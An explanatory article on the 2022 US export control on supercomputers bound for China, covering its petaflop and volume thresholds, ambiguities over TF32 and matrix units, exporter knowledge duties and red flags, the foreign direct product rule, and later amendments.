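# The 2022 US export control on Chinese supercomputers as a limit on whole computing clusters

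## What was the supercomputer control, and why was it written?

In October 2022 the United States required suppliers to get a licence before sending certain chips, computers and computer parts to anyone they knew would use them in a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) in double precision, or 200 petaflops in the less exact single precision. To meet the definition, a system had to contain that much computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a cube 35 feet on a side.

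Export controls on computing had mostly depended on the speed of the individual item. A chip or computer above a given speed needed a licence, and one below it usually did not. The October 2022 rule added a new limit of this kind for single chips. Its supercomputer control was a cluster-level measure, which means it limited the combined performance of many connected chips. It could therefore cover chips of modest speed if enough of them were going into the same machine. In April 2025 the US government used this control to stop sales of Nvidia's H20, which the limits on single chips had allowed.

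### Items, users and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It chairs a process that also includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover American-made goods anywhere in the world and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

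An exporter first works out its product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code on BIS's Commerce Control List. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the particular entry. So 3A090, the entry BIS created in 2022 for the most powerful AI chips, is in category 3, electronics, while 4A090, for computers that contain those chips, is in category 4, computers. Goods that fall under the EAR but match no entry on the list are labelled EAR99, and most ship without a licence.

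A licence is BIS's permission for an export that the rules otherwise prohibit. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means it will probably refuse them.

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces most of what an exporter must work out to four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. An item control depends on the answers to the first two, an end-user control on the third, and an end-use control on the fourth.

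The supercomputer control is an end-use control, which can apply to any buyer but depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. If the same ordinary server processor were sold to a Chinese company under an item control, the seller could check the datasheet to see whether it was restricted, but the datasheet would be the same whether the buyer wanted ten processors or fifty thousand. An end-user control can block even the most ordinary processor, but only if the government already knows the buyer's name and the buyer purchases under that name.

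### Petaflops and precision

A "flop" is one calculation on floating-point numbers, which computers store as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A teraflop is a trillion of these calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousand teraflops.

A supercomputer's speed can be stated as a theoretical peak or as a measured speed. The theoretical peak is the number of calculating units multiplied by the calculations each can finish in a tick of the chip's clock and by the clock speed. Real programs fall short of it because the units spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Measured speed comes from running a test program, usually High Performance Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a very large set of linear equations. Linpack supplies the scores for the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines.

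The 2022 definition uses a machine's theoretical peak performance. This is a sensible choice for a rule that sellers must apply to a customer's machine, because anyone with a parts list can calculate the peak, but only the operator can run the benchmark. However, two machines with the same peak can do quite different amounts of work.

Speed also depends on how exact the numbers are. Fewer bits per number means less data to move and smaller circuits, so a chip can do more calculations each second. Four formats matter here:

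| Format | Bits | Decimal digits, roughly | First whole number it cannot hold exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 16 | about 9 million billion |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 7 | 16,777,217 |
| TF32 (Nvidia's reduced format) | 32 in storage, 19 when multiplied | 3 | 2,049 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 3 | 2,049 |

Simulating a nuclear explosion, or the air around a hypersonic missile, generally requires FP64. The program divides space into cells and time into tiny steps, and each step starts from the results of the one before, so rounding errors can build up over a long run. Much of the physics also depends on small differences between large quantities, and subtracting nearly equal numbers loses precision. If two seven-digit numbers agree in their first five digits, their difference has only two meaningful digits.

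Training an AI system can tolerate far more rounding error. The computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal values by small amounts, and it estimates each adjustment from a small sample of the data. These estimates are already noisy, so a little rounding error does not do much harm, and later steps tend to correct it. Developers therefore do most of the multiplying in 16 bits, or in 8 or fewer on newer chips, and keep a more exact copy of the values where they need one. Chip makers have followed by favoring low-precision arithmetic, and an AI chip can be many times faster in 16 bits than in FP64.

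In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS adopted double-precision speed as its measure of computer performance, replacing an older measure that also counted calculations on shorter numbers. Inexpensive processors had by then gained special circuits for those calculations, to handle sound and video, and BIS found that counting them could overstate a machine's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. An interagency assessment concluded that double-precision speed was the most meaningful measure for export control. AI training now runs on arithmetic closely related to the short-number calculations that BIS stopped counting in 2006.

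The 2006 formula also roughly adjusted for the gap between peak and useful speed. It multiplied the peak of a vector computer (a specialised design that works on whole rows of numbers at once) by 0.9, and the peak of everything else by 0.3. BIS had agreed a licence threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 40-country export control group. For an ordinary cluster, that equals 2.5 teraflops of raw peak. The 2022 threshold of 100 petaflops, which is unweighted, is 40,000 times as high.

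BIS set the 2006 threshold where it did because China had already built clusters on the Top500 list from commodity parts, and BIS accepted that it could not usefully control that level of computing power. In 2022 it tried to control clusters again, at a much larger size and by a different legal route.

### The reasons BIS gave

In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers and had announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Exascale means 1,000 petaflops, ten times the double-precision threshold. BIS believed China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, and to help analyse battlefield effects. It believed China was also using them to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to support autonomous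 military systems, including ones for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also believed the Chinese state was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens without regard for basic human rights.

Officials cited surveillance prominently when they presented the rule. In BIS's accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Thea D. Rozman Kendler, then assistant secretary for export administration, said that China was using its supercomputing and AI capabilities to monitor its own people and fuel military modernisation.

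BIS gave both weapons simulation and AI as grounds for the rule. Weapons simulation is FP64 work, and the definition fits it well. It fits AI less closely, because it has no figure for 16-bit arithmetic. In a note to the definition in the EAR, BIS describes supercomputers as machines for computationally intensive tasks, "including scientific and engineering work", and does not mention AI. The drafters seem to have had a national laboratory in mind more than a data centre for training chatbots.

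The rule controls supercomputers by size rather than military purpose. BIS came closest to explaining this choice when it discussed a related part of the rule, on Americans who help Chinese chip factories. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which deliberately mixes civilian research and industry with defence work, makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for forbidden uses. A size test avoids this problem because the exporter only has to find out whether a machine is big enough to be controlled, not whether it will model warheads or weather.

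BIS estimated that the supercomputer control would bring in five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced chips and computers containing them. The control could have affected more than five sales a year, because a presumption of denial discourages applications. Still, the low estimate suggests that BIS had a short list of known sites in mind, and it had such a list by 2022.

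### The record behind the rule: 2015, 2019 and 2021

For seven years before the 2022 control, BIS had restricted Chinese supercomputing by adding individual organisations to the Entity List. Exports to listed organisations need a licence, often even for goods that could otherwise ship without one. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing one requires a unanimous vote.

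BIS added the first group to the Entity List in February 2015, through *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). The group was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and Tianhe-2 was then ranked the fastest computer in the world on the Top500. The US government believed that both machines were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". This listing contained the most specific accusation of the three, since it named the machines, the source of their parts and the kind of work. It was also the mildest, because BIS promised to consider licences for the four organisations case by case.

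BIS added five more names to the list in June 2019 and revised NUDT's entry. It later described all five as involved in exascale computing, but the 2019 notice identified only two of them, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, as leaders of China's exascale effort, alongside NUDT. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the People's Liberation Army owned Wuxi Jiangnan. The other three were Higon, a chip and electronics business in which Sugon held a majority stake, and two Chengdu chip companies in which Higon held stakes. BIS listed them because of the risk that those ties created. License applications for all five faced a presumption of denial.

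According to the same notice, NUDT had continued buying since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and from four addresses that were not on the list. This illustrates the weakness of controls that work by name. BIS added the alias and the addresses, and by then NUDT's own entry also carried a presumption of denial.

In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations, again with a presumption of denial. Four were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The others were Sunway Microelectronics, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and Tianjin Phytium Information Technology (Phytium), which designs processors. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that supercomputing is vital to "many – perhaps almost all –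 modern weapons and national security systems". The legal finding was vaguer than the one in 2015. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that the seven had obtained American goods for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it does not tie any of the seven to a particular machine or weapon.

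The three listings added sixteen organisations to the Entity List in six years. The 2015 listing covered a university that had built two machines and the centres that housed them, and the later ones added computer makers, chip designers and more centres. All sixteen were among the 28 listed entities on which BIS tightened restrictions in October 2022. But a new institute, or an old one under a new name, could still order parts until US officials noticed it and the committee voted to list it. A control on any sufficiently large machine in China, whoever owned it, would apply without a new listing. BIS cited all three listings as background to the rule. It did not explicitly say that the supercomputer control was meant to fix this gap in the Entity List, but that is the most natural reading of why it wanted both the list and the control.

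BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages. The limits on chip-making equipment applied immediately, and those on American citizens and companies applied five days later. The supercomputer control took effect on 21 October, together with the new limits on advanced chips. In January 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the October controls to Macau.

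## What counts as a supercomputer under the rule?

BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, part 772 of the EAR, defines a supercomputer as a computing "system" with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of 100 petaflops or more in FP64, or 200 or more in FP32, within an "envelope" of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Two explanatory notes accompany the definition. The wording was still the same on 11 August 2026.

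The definition is less exact than its numerical limits make it look, because BIS did not specify how to count petaflops or measure the space a machine occupies. This hardly matters for a machine far above or below the limits, but whether an AI cluster near them counts as a supercomputer can depend on which performance figure from a chip's datasheet the exporter uses.

### The two speeds

The EAR defines "system" broadly, as any combination of equipment, parts, firmware or software that "operate together to perform a function". Servers from several suppliers can form one system, even if each could run on its own.

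An exporter finds the "collective" capacity by adding up the capacities of the processors in the system, presumably including the ordinary processors beside the AI chips. "Maximum theoretical" means the theoretical peak. BIS already had a formula for computers with many chips, the 2006 double-precision measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, which it still uses for computers in ECCN 4A003. It did not use that formula for the supercomputer definition or supply another one.

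A machine needs to reach only one of the two speeds. For many processors the two limits are equivalent, because a processor built for scientific work can typically do twice as many calculations per second in FP32 as in FP64. The FP32 limit matters for AI chips designed with little FP64 speed. A cluster of such chips might have only a few petaflops of FP64 and still qualify with 200 petaflops of FP32.

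### The volume

In Note 1, BIS illustrates the envelope with a rack 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, and a floor of 6,400 square feet. Multiplying that floor area by the height of the rack gives 41,600 cubic feet. The floor would be a square 80 feet on a side, with room for 400 such racks if they stood shoulder to shoulder with no aisles. Dividing the two speeds by the volume gives the density that the definition implies:

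| | FP64 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole envelope (41,600 cubic feet) | 100 petaflops | 200 petaflops |
| One of 400 racks (104 cubic feet) | 250 teraflops | 500 teraflops |
| One cubic foot | 2.4 teraflops | 4.8 teraflops |

These densities are the lowest at which a machine can fit 100 petaflops of FP64, or 200 of FP32, into one envelope. They are not limits in themselves, so a single cabinet with only a few petaflops in total can be far denser and still fall outside the definition.

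Note 1 also allows the envelope to include empty floor between racks, and adjacent floors of a building if the machine occupies more than one. An operator therefore cannot escape the definition just by leaving aisles or moving half the racks upstairs. But the empty space counts toward the 41,600 cubic feet, so an operator could escape the definition by spreading the racks thinly enough to exceed that volume. The volume limit probably exists to separate a single machine from computing power scattered around a large site, which would otherwise eventually add up to 100 petaflops.

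### What BIS has clarified

Note 2 describes a typical supercomputer as a multi-rack system with thousands of "closely coupled" cores that work in parallel over a network and use enough power to need cooling. A core is a part of a processor that carries out calculations, and a single AI chip can have thousands of them by manufacturers' counts. BIS adds that memory may be shared, distributed or both. In a shared-memory machine all the processors read the same memory, while in a distributed one each server has its own memory and sends messages to the others. Large AI clusters mostly use distributed memory, so the note makes it hard to argue that a cluster is merely a collection of separate computers.

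When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule in October 2023, it answered a public comment asking what "closely coupled" meant and whether the type of connection mattered. BIS said it meant cores in the same location with a high-speed connection, such as InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, or Ethernet, the ordinary kind found in offices and data centres. Computers connected over long distances through the internet would not qualify. BIS also confirmed that Note 2 is only a general description and adds no requirements to the main definition, so a machine that meets the numerical thresholds is a supercomputer even if its owner calls it a cloud data centre.

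Another commenter complained that the threshold was easy to reach, and that the rule could then stop even a laptop intended for use in a supercomputer. The commenter asked BIS to identify the items of real concern. BIS replied that it had already done so, pointed to the definition's "clear technical parameters", and repeated them.

Only those two of the 78 replies deal with the wording of the definition. BIS's first published answers, from October 2022, dealt with other matters, such as what counts as a chip factory, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The updated version, *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), has no question on the supercomputer definition either. None of this guidance settles which kinds of arithmetic count or how to measure the volume.

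### Does TF32 count as single precision?

Nvidia's TF32 format uses 32 bits to store a number but only 19 to multiply it, and whether it counts toward the rule's 200-petaflop threshold makes a large difference for AI clusters. Nvidia's H20 can do 44 teraflops in FP32 and 74 in TF32, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A cluster of H20s therefore reaches 200 petaflops at about 2,700 chips if TF32 counts, and at about 4,500 if it does not.

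The gap can be much wider on newer hardware. For the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 AI chips, Nvidia lists 5.8 petaflops in FP32 and 180 in TF32. It would take two of these racks to exceed the limit using the TF32 figure and 35 using the FP32 figure. The TF32 figure also includes a doubling of nominal speed from "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. BIS has not explained whether a "maximum theoretical" speed includes that doubling.

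IFP, which wanted the government to stop H20 sales, counted TF32, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Programs can feed ordinary 32-bit numbers into TF32 calculations and get 32-bit results back, and BIS put "(32-bit)" right after "single-precision" in the definition. The word "maximum" also suggests using the highest figure available. BIS cited China's AI ambitions as one reason for the rule, and TF32 exists mainly for AI.

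The argument against counting TF32 as single precision is that engineers ordinarily use that term for FP32. TF32 is no more exact than half precision, and Nvidia lists TF32 and FP32 on separate lines. In 2006, BIS also abandoned an older measure of computer performance partly because it counted arithmetic on numbers with few bits.

The rule's wording alone seems to favor leaving TF32 out. An exporter who relied on that reading would still be taking a risk, because BIS has not endorsed it in its published answers and the rule's purpose supports including TF32.

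### Do matrix units count towards FP64?

Most AI chips have matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, alongside their ordinary calculating units. A matrix unit multiplies blocks of numbers at once, and on some chips it can do so in FP64. Nvidia rated its A100 at 9.7 teraflops of FP64 on the ordinary units and 19.5 on the matrix units. A cluster of A100s would need about twice as many chips to reach 100 petaflops if only the ordinary units counted.

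Counting the matrix units seems right, because BIS chose theoretical peak performance as its measure and the calculations are 64-bit, so the doubt about TF32 does not arise. A simulation that does not consist largely of matrix multiplication gains little from these units, so the higher figure can overstate what the machine would do for a weapons designer, but any theoretical peak can do the same. On the GB200, the choice makes no difference because Nvidia gives the same FP64 speed for both kinds of unit.

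### How BIS fixed the counting for single chips

BIS faced a similar problem with ECCN 3A090, the entry for the most powerful AI chips. The 2022 version measured a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Commenters objected that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide, but after consulting its technical advisory committee it decided to rewrite the entry instead.

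The new measure, "total processing performance" (TPP), is still speed multiplied by bit length, but it comes with detailed notes on the calculation. An exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, uses whichever number format gives the highest score, and ignores any gain from sparsity.

Whether TF32 is "really" a 32-bit format doesn't matter for TPP. The H20 does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 74 trillion in TF32. Multiplying these rates by 8, 16 and 32 bits respectively gives 2,368 each time. If BIS treated TF32 as a 19-bit format, the TF32 score would fall, but the chip's TPP would still be 2,368 because the exporter uses the highest score. The classification does matter under the supercomputer definition, which doesn't adjust for bit length and counts arithmetic that qualifies as single precision in full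 but ignores 16-bit arithmetic, however fast.

TPP could also measure groups of chips. Applicants for AI chip licences must state the total TPP of each item they want to export, which they calculate by adding up the TPP of the chips inside, according to the regulation's text as republished on CustomsMobile. BIS could have defined a supercomputer in TPP when it revised the rule in 2023, but it left the petaflop thresholds unchanged.

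### Where does one machine end?

Under BIS's reply on "closely coupled" cores, a hall full of servers on one fast network can be a supercomputer, but a group of data centres connected through the internet cannot. Such a group would also be too spread out to fit in the rule's envelope. The reply is less helpful for classifying an ordinary cloud data centre. Its servers are in the same location and use Ethernet, which BIS accepts as a high-speed connection, but at any moment they may be doing unrelated work for hundreds of customers.

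An exporter could argue that those servers do not "operate together to perform a function" because no single job uses them all. BIS could reply that the definition concerns theoretical capacity, and that the operator could run one job across the whole hall by changing some software settings. BIS's argument is stronger when the network is fast enough for such a job. It is difficult to call the hall one system if the operator has split it into separate networks with only a slow connection between them.

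The definition is harder to apply to neighbouring rooms. Suppose an operator puts 60 petaflops of FP64 in each of two halls and runs the same calculation across both. The halls form one system with 120 petaflops, so whether it counts as a supercomputer depends on how much of it fits in a 41,600-cubic-foot envelope. If the halls share a wall, the envelope might well take in enough of both. BIS lets an envelope cover adjacent floors despite the concrete between them, so an ordinary wall should not matter. If the halls are on opposite sides of a car park, an envelope could take in both only if it came in two pieces, and the word "envelope" suggests one continuous boundary.

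BIS has a simpler rule for chip factories. In its 2023 FAQs, it treats each building as a separate "facility", even when several are on the same company campus. Exporters cannot safely apply that rule to computers, because the supercomputer definition uses "system" rather than "facility".

BIS has also given a confusing answer about data storage equipment. A commenter asked it to confirm that freestanding storage in its own cabinet was not a "component" under the supercomputer control. BIS replied that such equipment is not a component of a computer, then said in the next sentence that it is a "component" for the purposes of the same paragraph of the rule. Whether storage cabinets count as inside the envelope matters because they take up floor space without adding to a machine's petaflops.

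### Can a machine be too big to count?

Does a machine count as a supercomputer if it is too large for the rule's 41,600-cubic-foot envelope, but the part of it within any space that size exceeds the performance threshold? For example, a machine with 300 petaflops of FP64 spread evenly through a 100,000-cubic-foot hall is far too large for the envelope, but any 41,600-cubic-foot block of the hall contains about 125 petaflops, which is above the threshold.

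The rule's wording arguably excludes a machine that takes up more than 41,600 cubic feet. BIS wrote of a "41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope", and "or smaller" makes most sense as a description of the size of the whole machine. If the envelope could be any block of space inside the hall, "or smaller" would add nothing, because a smaller block always fits inside one of 41,600 cubic feet.

But that reading would let the owner of a controlled machine escape the rule by adding racks until the machine outgrew the envelope, so the largest supercomputers would be the most likely to escape. The grammar allows a more sensible reading, in which a machine counts if it has 100 petaflops within some envelope of the stated size, even if the rest of it lies outside. IFP appears to read the rule this way, since it treats 41,600 cubic feet as the allowance "for every" 200 petaflops. "Or smaller" would then confirm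 that compact machines count too. BIS probably meant this, although it has not said so in its replies or FAQs.

On that reading, whether a large, evenly spaced machine counts as a supercomputer depends on its density. If the same 300 petaflops filled 200,000 cubic feet, each envelope-sized block would hold only about 62 petaflops, and the machine would fall outside the definition despite having three times the threshold speed.

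### Cooling, aisles and ceilings

IFP noted that the definition does not specify whether cooling systems count toward the volume, or how much floor space it is reasonable to include. An exporter who wants to stay outside the definition would want to count as much space as possible, because extra space lowers the computing density. To justify including cooling systems, the exporter could cite Note 2, where BIS mentions cooling as a typical feature of a supercomputer, and the EAR's broad definition of a system, which covers any equipment that operates together with the rest.

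If any sufficiently dense block counts, though, BIS could draw the envelope around the racks and leave out most of the cooling plant, such as chillers on the roof or in the next room. It could hardly leave out coolers that stand in the rows between the racks, because the envelope would have to bend around each one.

The choice of height may make more difference. BIS used the height of a rack in its example, which suggests that the space above the racks does not count. If BIS measured from floor to ceiling in a room 13 feet high, the envelope would cover only 3,200 square feet, half the area given in Note 1.

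IFP considered a plausible layout for H20s, with eight chips per server, four servers per rack, and 85 racks in two rows. This cluster would reach 200 petaflops if TF32 counts. The racks would occupy 6,375 cubic feet, and the aisles would bring the total to about 15,300, well under half the envelope. If only FP32 counts, the cluster would need more chips and the same layout would grow to about 25,700 cubic feet, which would still fit. But IFP measured only to the top of its seven-foot racks. Measured to a 13-foot ceiling, the FP32 version would take up nearly 48,000 cubic feet, so a cluster with exactly 200 petaflops would not meet the definition.

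## What did the rule forbid, and what did an exporter have to know?

The control, section 744.23 of the EAR, restricts suppliers and does not forbid a Chinese organisation to own or run a supercomputer. A supplier needs a licence if the item is on a short list of classifications, it is going to a supercomputer in China or into a part for one, and the supplier has "knowledge" of this when the item ships. If any of these conditions is not met, the control doesn't require a licence, although another part of the EAR might.

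The section covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside China to a new user or use. In BIS's 29-step procedure for exporters, end-use controls come at step 13, after the exporter has classified the item and checked whether its destination requires a licence. An item can therefore pass every earlier check and still be restricted because of its end use.

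### Which items and which uses?

BIS listed the classifications in October 2022 and has not changed them since:

| Type of item | ECCNs |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004, 5A992 |
| Computers, electronic assemblies and components | 4A003, 4A004, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004, 5A992 |

Many of these goods are ordinary. 3A991 and 4A994 cover lower-level chips and computers, which BIS otherwise controls mainly for anti-terrorism reasons, so they usually need a licence for Iran or North Korea but not for China. The codes beginning with 5A include common computing equipment that has encryption functions. The lists leave out the AI chips and computers in 3A090 and 4A090, which already needed a licence for China. They also leave out software, technical know-how and anything labelled EAR99, so a company selling chillers for the machine room would not need a licence under this control,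 even if it knew they would cool a supercomputer.

A supplier needs a licence if an item will be used to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish a supercomputer. It also needs one if the item will go into a component or piece of equipment for a supercomputer, or be used to develop or produce that component or equipment. In its October 2023 revision, BIS gave the example of a chip for a server that will go into a supercomputer, a case where the chip's supplier may never deal with the supercomputer's operator.

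The rule is less clear about equipment that is merely nearby. One commenter asked about network gear for a supercomputer manufacturer's office network. BIS agreed that the gear falls outside the section if it plays no part in the listed activities, but told exporters to check how the office network relates to those activities. BIS also said it takes "an expansive view" of which items count as used in development and production. Reselling a finished supercomputer is not itself a listed use, but a reseller who goes ahead knowing of a past or intended violation could break a separate rule.

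The control applies only to a supercomputer that is in China or on its way there. It does not cover a machine that a Chinese company runs in Malaysia, or computing time that the company rents from a foreign data centre. When a commenter warned about renting, BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. A neighbouring paragraph of section 744.23, on advanced chips, does apply to Chinese companies abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still covers their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

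### What counts as knowledge?

Under the EAR, "knowledge" means actual knowledge of a fact or awareness that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. For this control, the supplier must know both that the item is going into a particular machine or a part for it, and that the machine is, or will be, large enough to count as a supercomputer.

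Whether the rule applies to an export depends on what the supplier knows at the time. A commenter noted that an operator could buy a system below the threshold and later enlarge it with parts from someone else. The commenter said exporters might therefore have to collect a signed statement of intended use from every computer installation in China, whatever its size, and asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers instead. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List. It expected exporters to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business, not to obtain a statement from every Chinese computer user.

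BIS was stricter about chip factories than about supercomputers. Under another paragraph of section 744.23, a supplier of certain chip-making goods needs a licence if it doesn't know whether a Chinese factory produces advanced chips. BIS has long had a similar rule for missiles and drones whose range the exporter cannot determine. It wrote no such rule for supercomputers, so a supplier who honestly cannot tell whether a machine will be big enough to count as one does not need a licence for that reason alone. A stricter rule would have been burdensome, since almost any large sale of servers to China leaves some doubt about how the buyer will connect them.

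### When does a supplier have to ask?

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* sets out the supplier's duties. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for. The supplier can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the supplier must ask questions and then reconsider everything it knows. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise, the supplier should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

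A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss how customers will use a product. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor in enforcement. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the company may be held to know what a customer told a salesperson even if its compliance department never heard of it.

Three of the numbered red flags mention supercomputers:

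- The customer is known to develop or produce items for companies in China, or another covered country, that are involved with supercomputers (number 17).
- The exporter knows that the customer intends to develop or produce supercomputers in future that section 744.23 would restrict (number 18).
- The final owner or user is uncertain, particularly for goods such as supercomputers, where the seller would typically know (number 21).

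In the control's first year, exporters had only the general red flags to go by. BIS added red flags 17 and 18 in October 2023, as part of a group of five, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added red flag 21 that December. None of the three gives an order size that should worry a seller, which is probably what a server distributor would most like to know.

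### A distributor and a cloud company

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 700 servers from an American distributor without saying how it will connect them. Each server falls under 4A994 and holds eight AI chips, each capable of 40 teraflops in FP32. One server therefore has 320 teraflops, and the whole order has 224 petaflops, above the FP32 threshold of 200 petaflops. With four servers to a rack and the spacing that IFP assumed for its H20 cluster, the order would fill 175 racks and about 31,500 cubic feet, which is within the 41,600 cubic feet in the rule's definition of a supercomputer.

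The servers will count as a supercomputer if the company puts them all in one hall on one fast network. Dividing them equally among three cities will instead create three systems of about 75 petaflops each, none of which will qualify unless it is connected to other equipment on the same site.

The distributor does not yet know which of these will happen. The customer's silence is weak evidence if nobody has asked, and BIS has not made order size alone a red flag. But BIS warns that its list of red flags is incomplete, and the distributor can see from its own paperwork that the order is large enough to build a controlled machine. If the customer also wants high-speed switches and delivery to a single address, shipping without asking questions would be hard to justify. The distributor should ask where the servers are going, how the customer will connect them, and what is already there.

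The distributor could ship without a licence if it had credible evidence of three separate sites. That evidence might include public information, market data and a signed end-use statement, which BIS has named as parts of appropriate due diligence. If the customer refuses to answer, the distributor should cancel the order or apply for a licence. Shipping anyway would risk a finding that it had "knowledge".

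The threshold applies to the finished machine. An order for 200 servers would attract less attention because it comes to only 64 petaflops, but it needs a licence if one of the distributor's salespeople knows that the customer already has 150 petaflops on the same network in the same hall, since the total will be 214.

A customer could therefore get around the rule by buying from four distributors and telling none of them about the others. Each could in good faith ship its share without a licence, and the customer's concealment would not make the sellers guilty. To stop such sales, BIS would itself have to find out about the project and then name the customer on the Entity List or warn the sellers.

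A manufacturer that sells through a distributor may not know the final customer. In 2022 BIS recommended that suppliers try to find out from a reseller who will actually use the product and for what. If the reseller has no customer yet, the supplier can ask it to promise in writing either to report back once it has one or to check the sale and apply for any necessary licence itself. BIS calls this good practice but does not require it.

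### What about goods made outside the United States?

If the distributor were in Singapore and the servers came from a factory in Taiwan, the sale could still fall under the EAR through the supercomputer foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(i). The rule can cover a foreign-made item that is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It can also cover an item made in a foreign plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is such a direct product. A processor made in Taiwan can therefore be covered because of the equipment that made it, even if no part of the processor passed through the United States.

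For the rule to apply, the seller must also know that the item will help to develop, produce, operate or service a supercomputer in China, or will go into a part for one. For American goods, whether the seller needs a licence depends on this knowledge. For goods that only this rule covers, whether the EAR apply at all depends on it too. A Taiwanese server bound for a small web host in Shanghai could be outside American jurisdiction, while an identical server from the same factory would need an American licence if the seller knew it was going into a supercomputer.

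BIS wrote that the items under the foreign direct product rule "generally" match those in section 744.23. The match is imperfect because the rule has no list of classifications for the finished item, so some foreign goods can come under the EAR without needing a licence under the supercomputer control. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to exclude EAR99 goods and others with only anti-terrorism controls, and warned that foreign manufacturers would otherwise start designing products without American technology. BIS refused to narrow the rule.

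Another commenter predicted that some foreign manufacturers would break the rules because they did not understand them or could not get the necessary information. BIS accepted that it had added to their burden but argued that a company could usually rule out most foreign direct product rules quickly. It also widened the use of a model certificate, in which a supplier confirms that its product could fall under the EAR. The certificate helps a company learn where a product came from, but it is less useful for learning what a customer several sales away is building.

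A separate foreign direct product rule covers the 28 organisations on which BIS tightened its Entity List restrictions in 2022. It depends on whether one of them is involved, so a foreign seller does not have to work out whether the goods are going into a supercomputer.

### What happens if a licence is needed?

The EAR contain licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a licence. None is available for the supercomputer control. BIS gave the example of a replacement part under 3A001 that could normally go to China under an exception for repairs. If the part is for a supercomputer, the supplier must apply for a licence.

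A commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions for replacement parts if the equipment had reached China lawfully before the October 2022 rule. BIS declined because such parts are so important to keeping machines running. The control therefore affects existing supercomputers as well as new ones, and a lawful original sale does not entitle the owner to spare parts.

In 2022 BIS reviewed every application under the supercomputer control with a presumption of denial. The section's exception for American and allied companies in China covered only advanced chip factories. The newer text, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, gives a presumption of approval to users headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another covered country holds a majority stake. BIS also now reviews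 an application case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and does not need a licence under the section. Case-by-case review may help few Chinese buyers, since the foreign direct product rule puts many foreign chips under the same licence requirement.

### How has the text changed?

| | October 2022 | After the January 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the supercomputer is | China | China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5 |
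| Items covered | Listed chips, computers and components | Same lists |
| Uses covered | Included the general word "use" | "Use" removed, specific activities kept |
| Licence exceptions | None | None |
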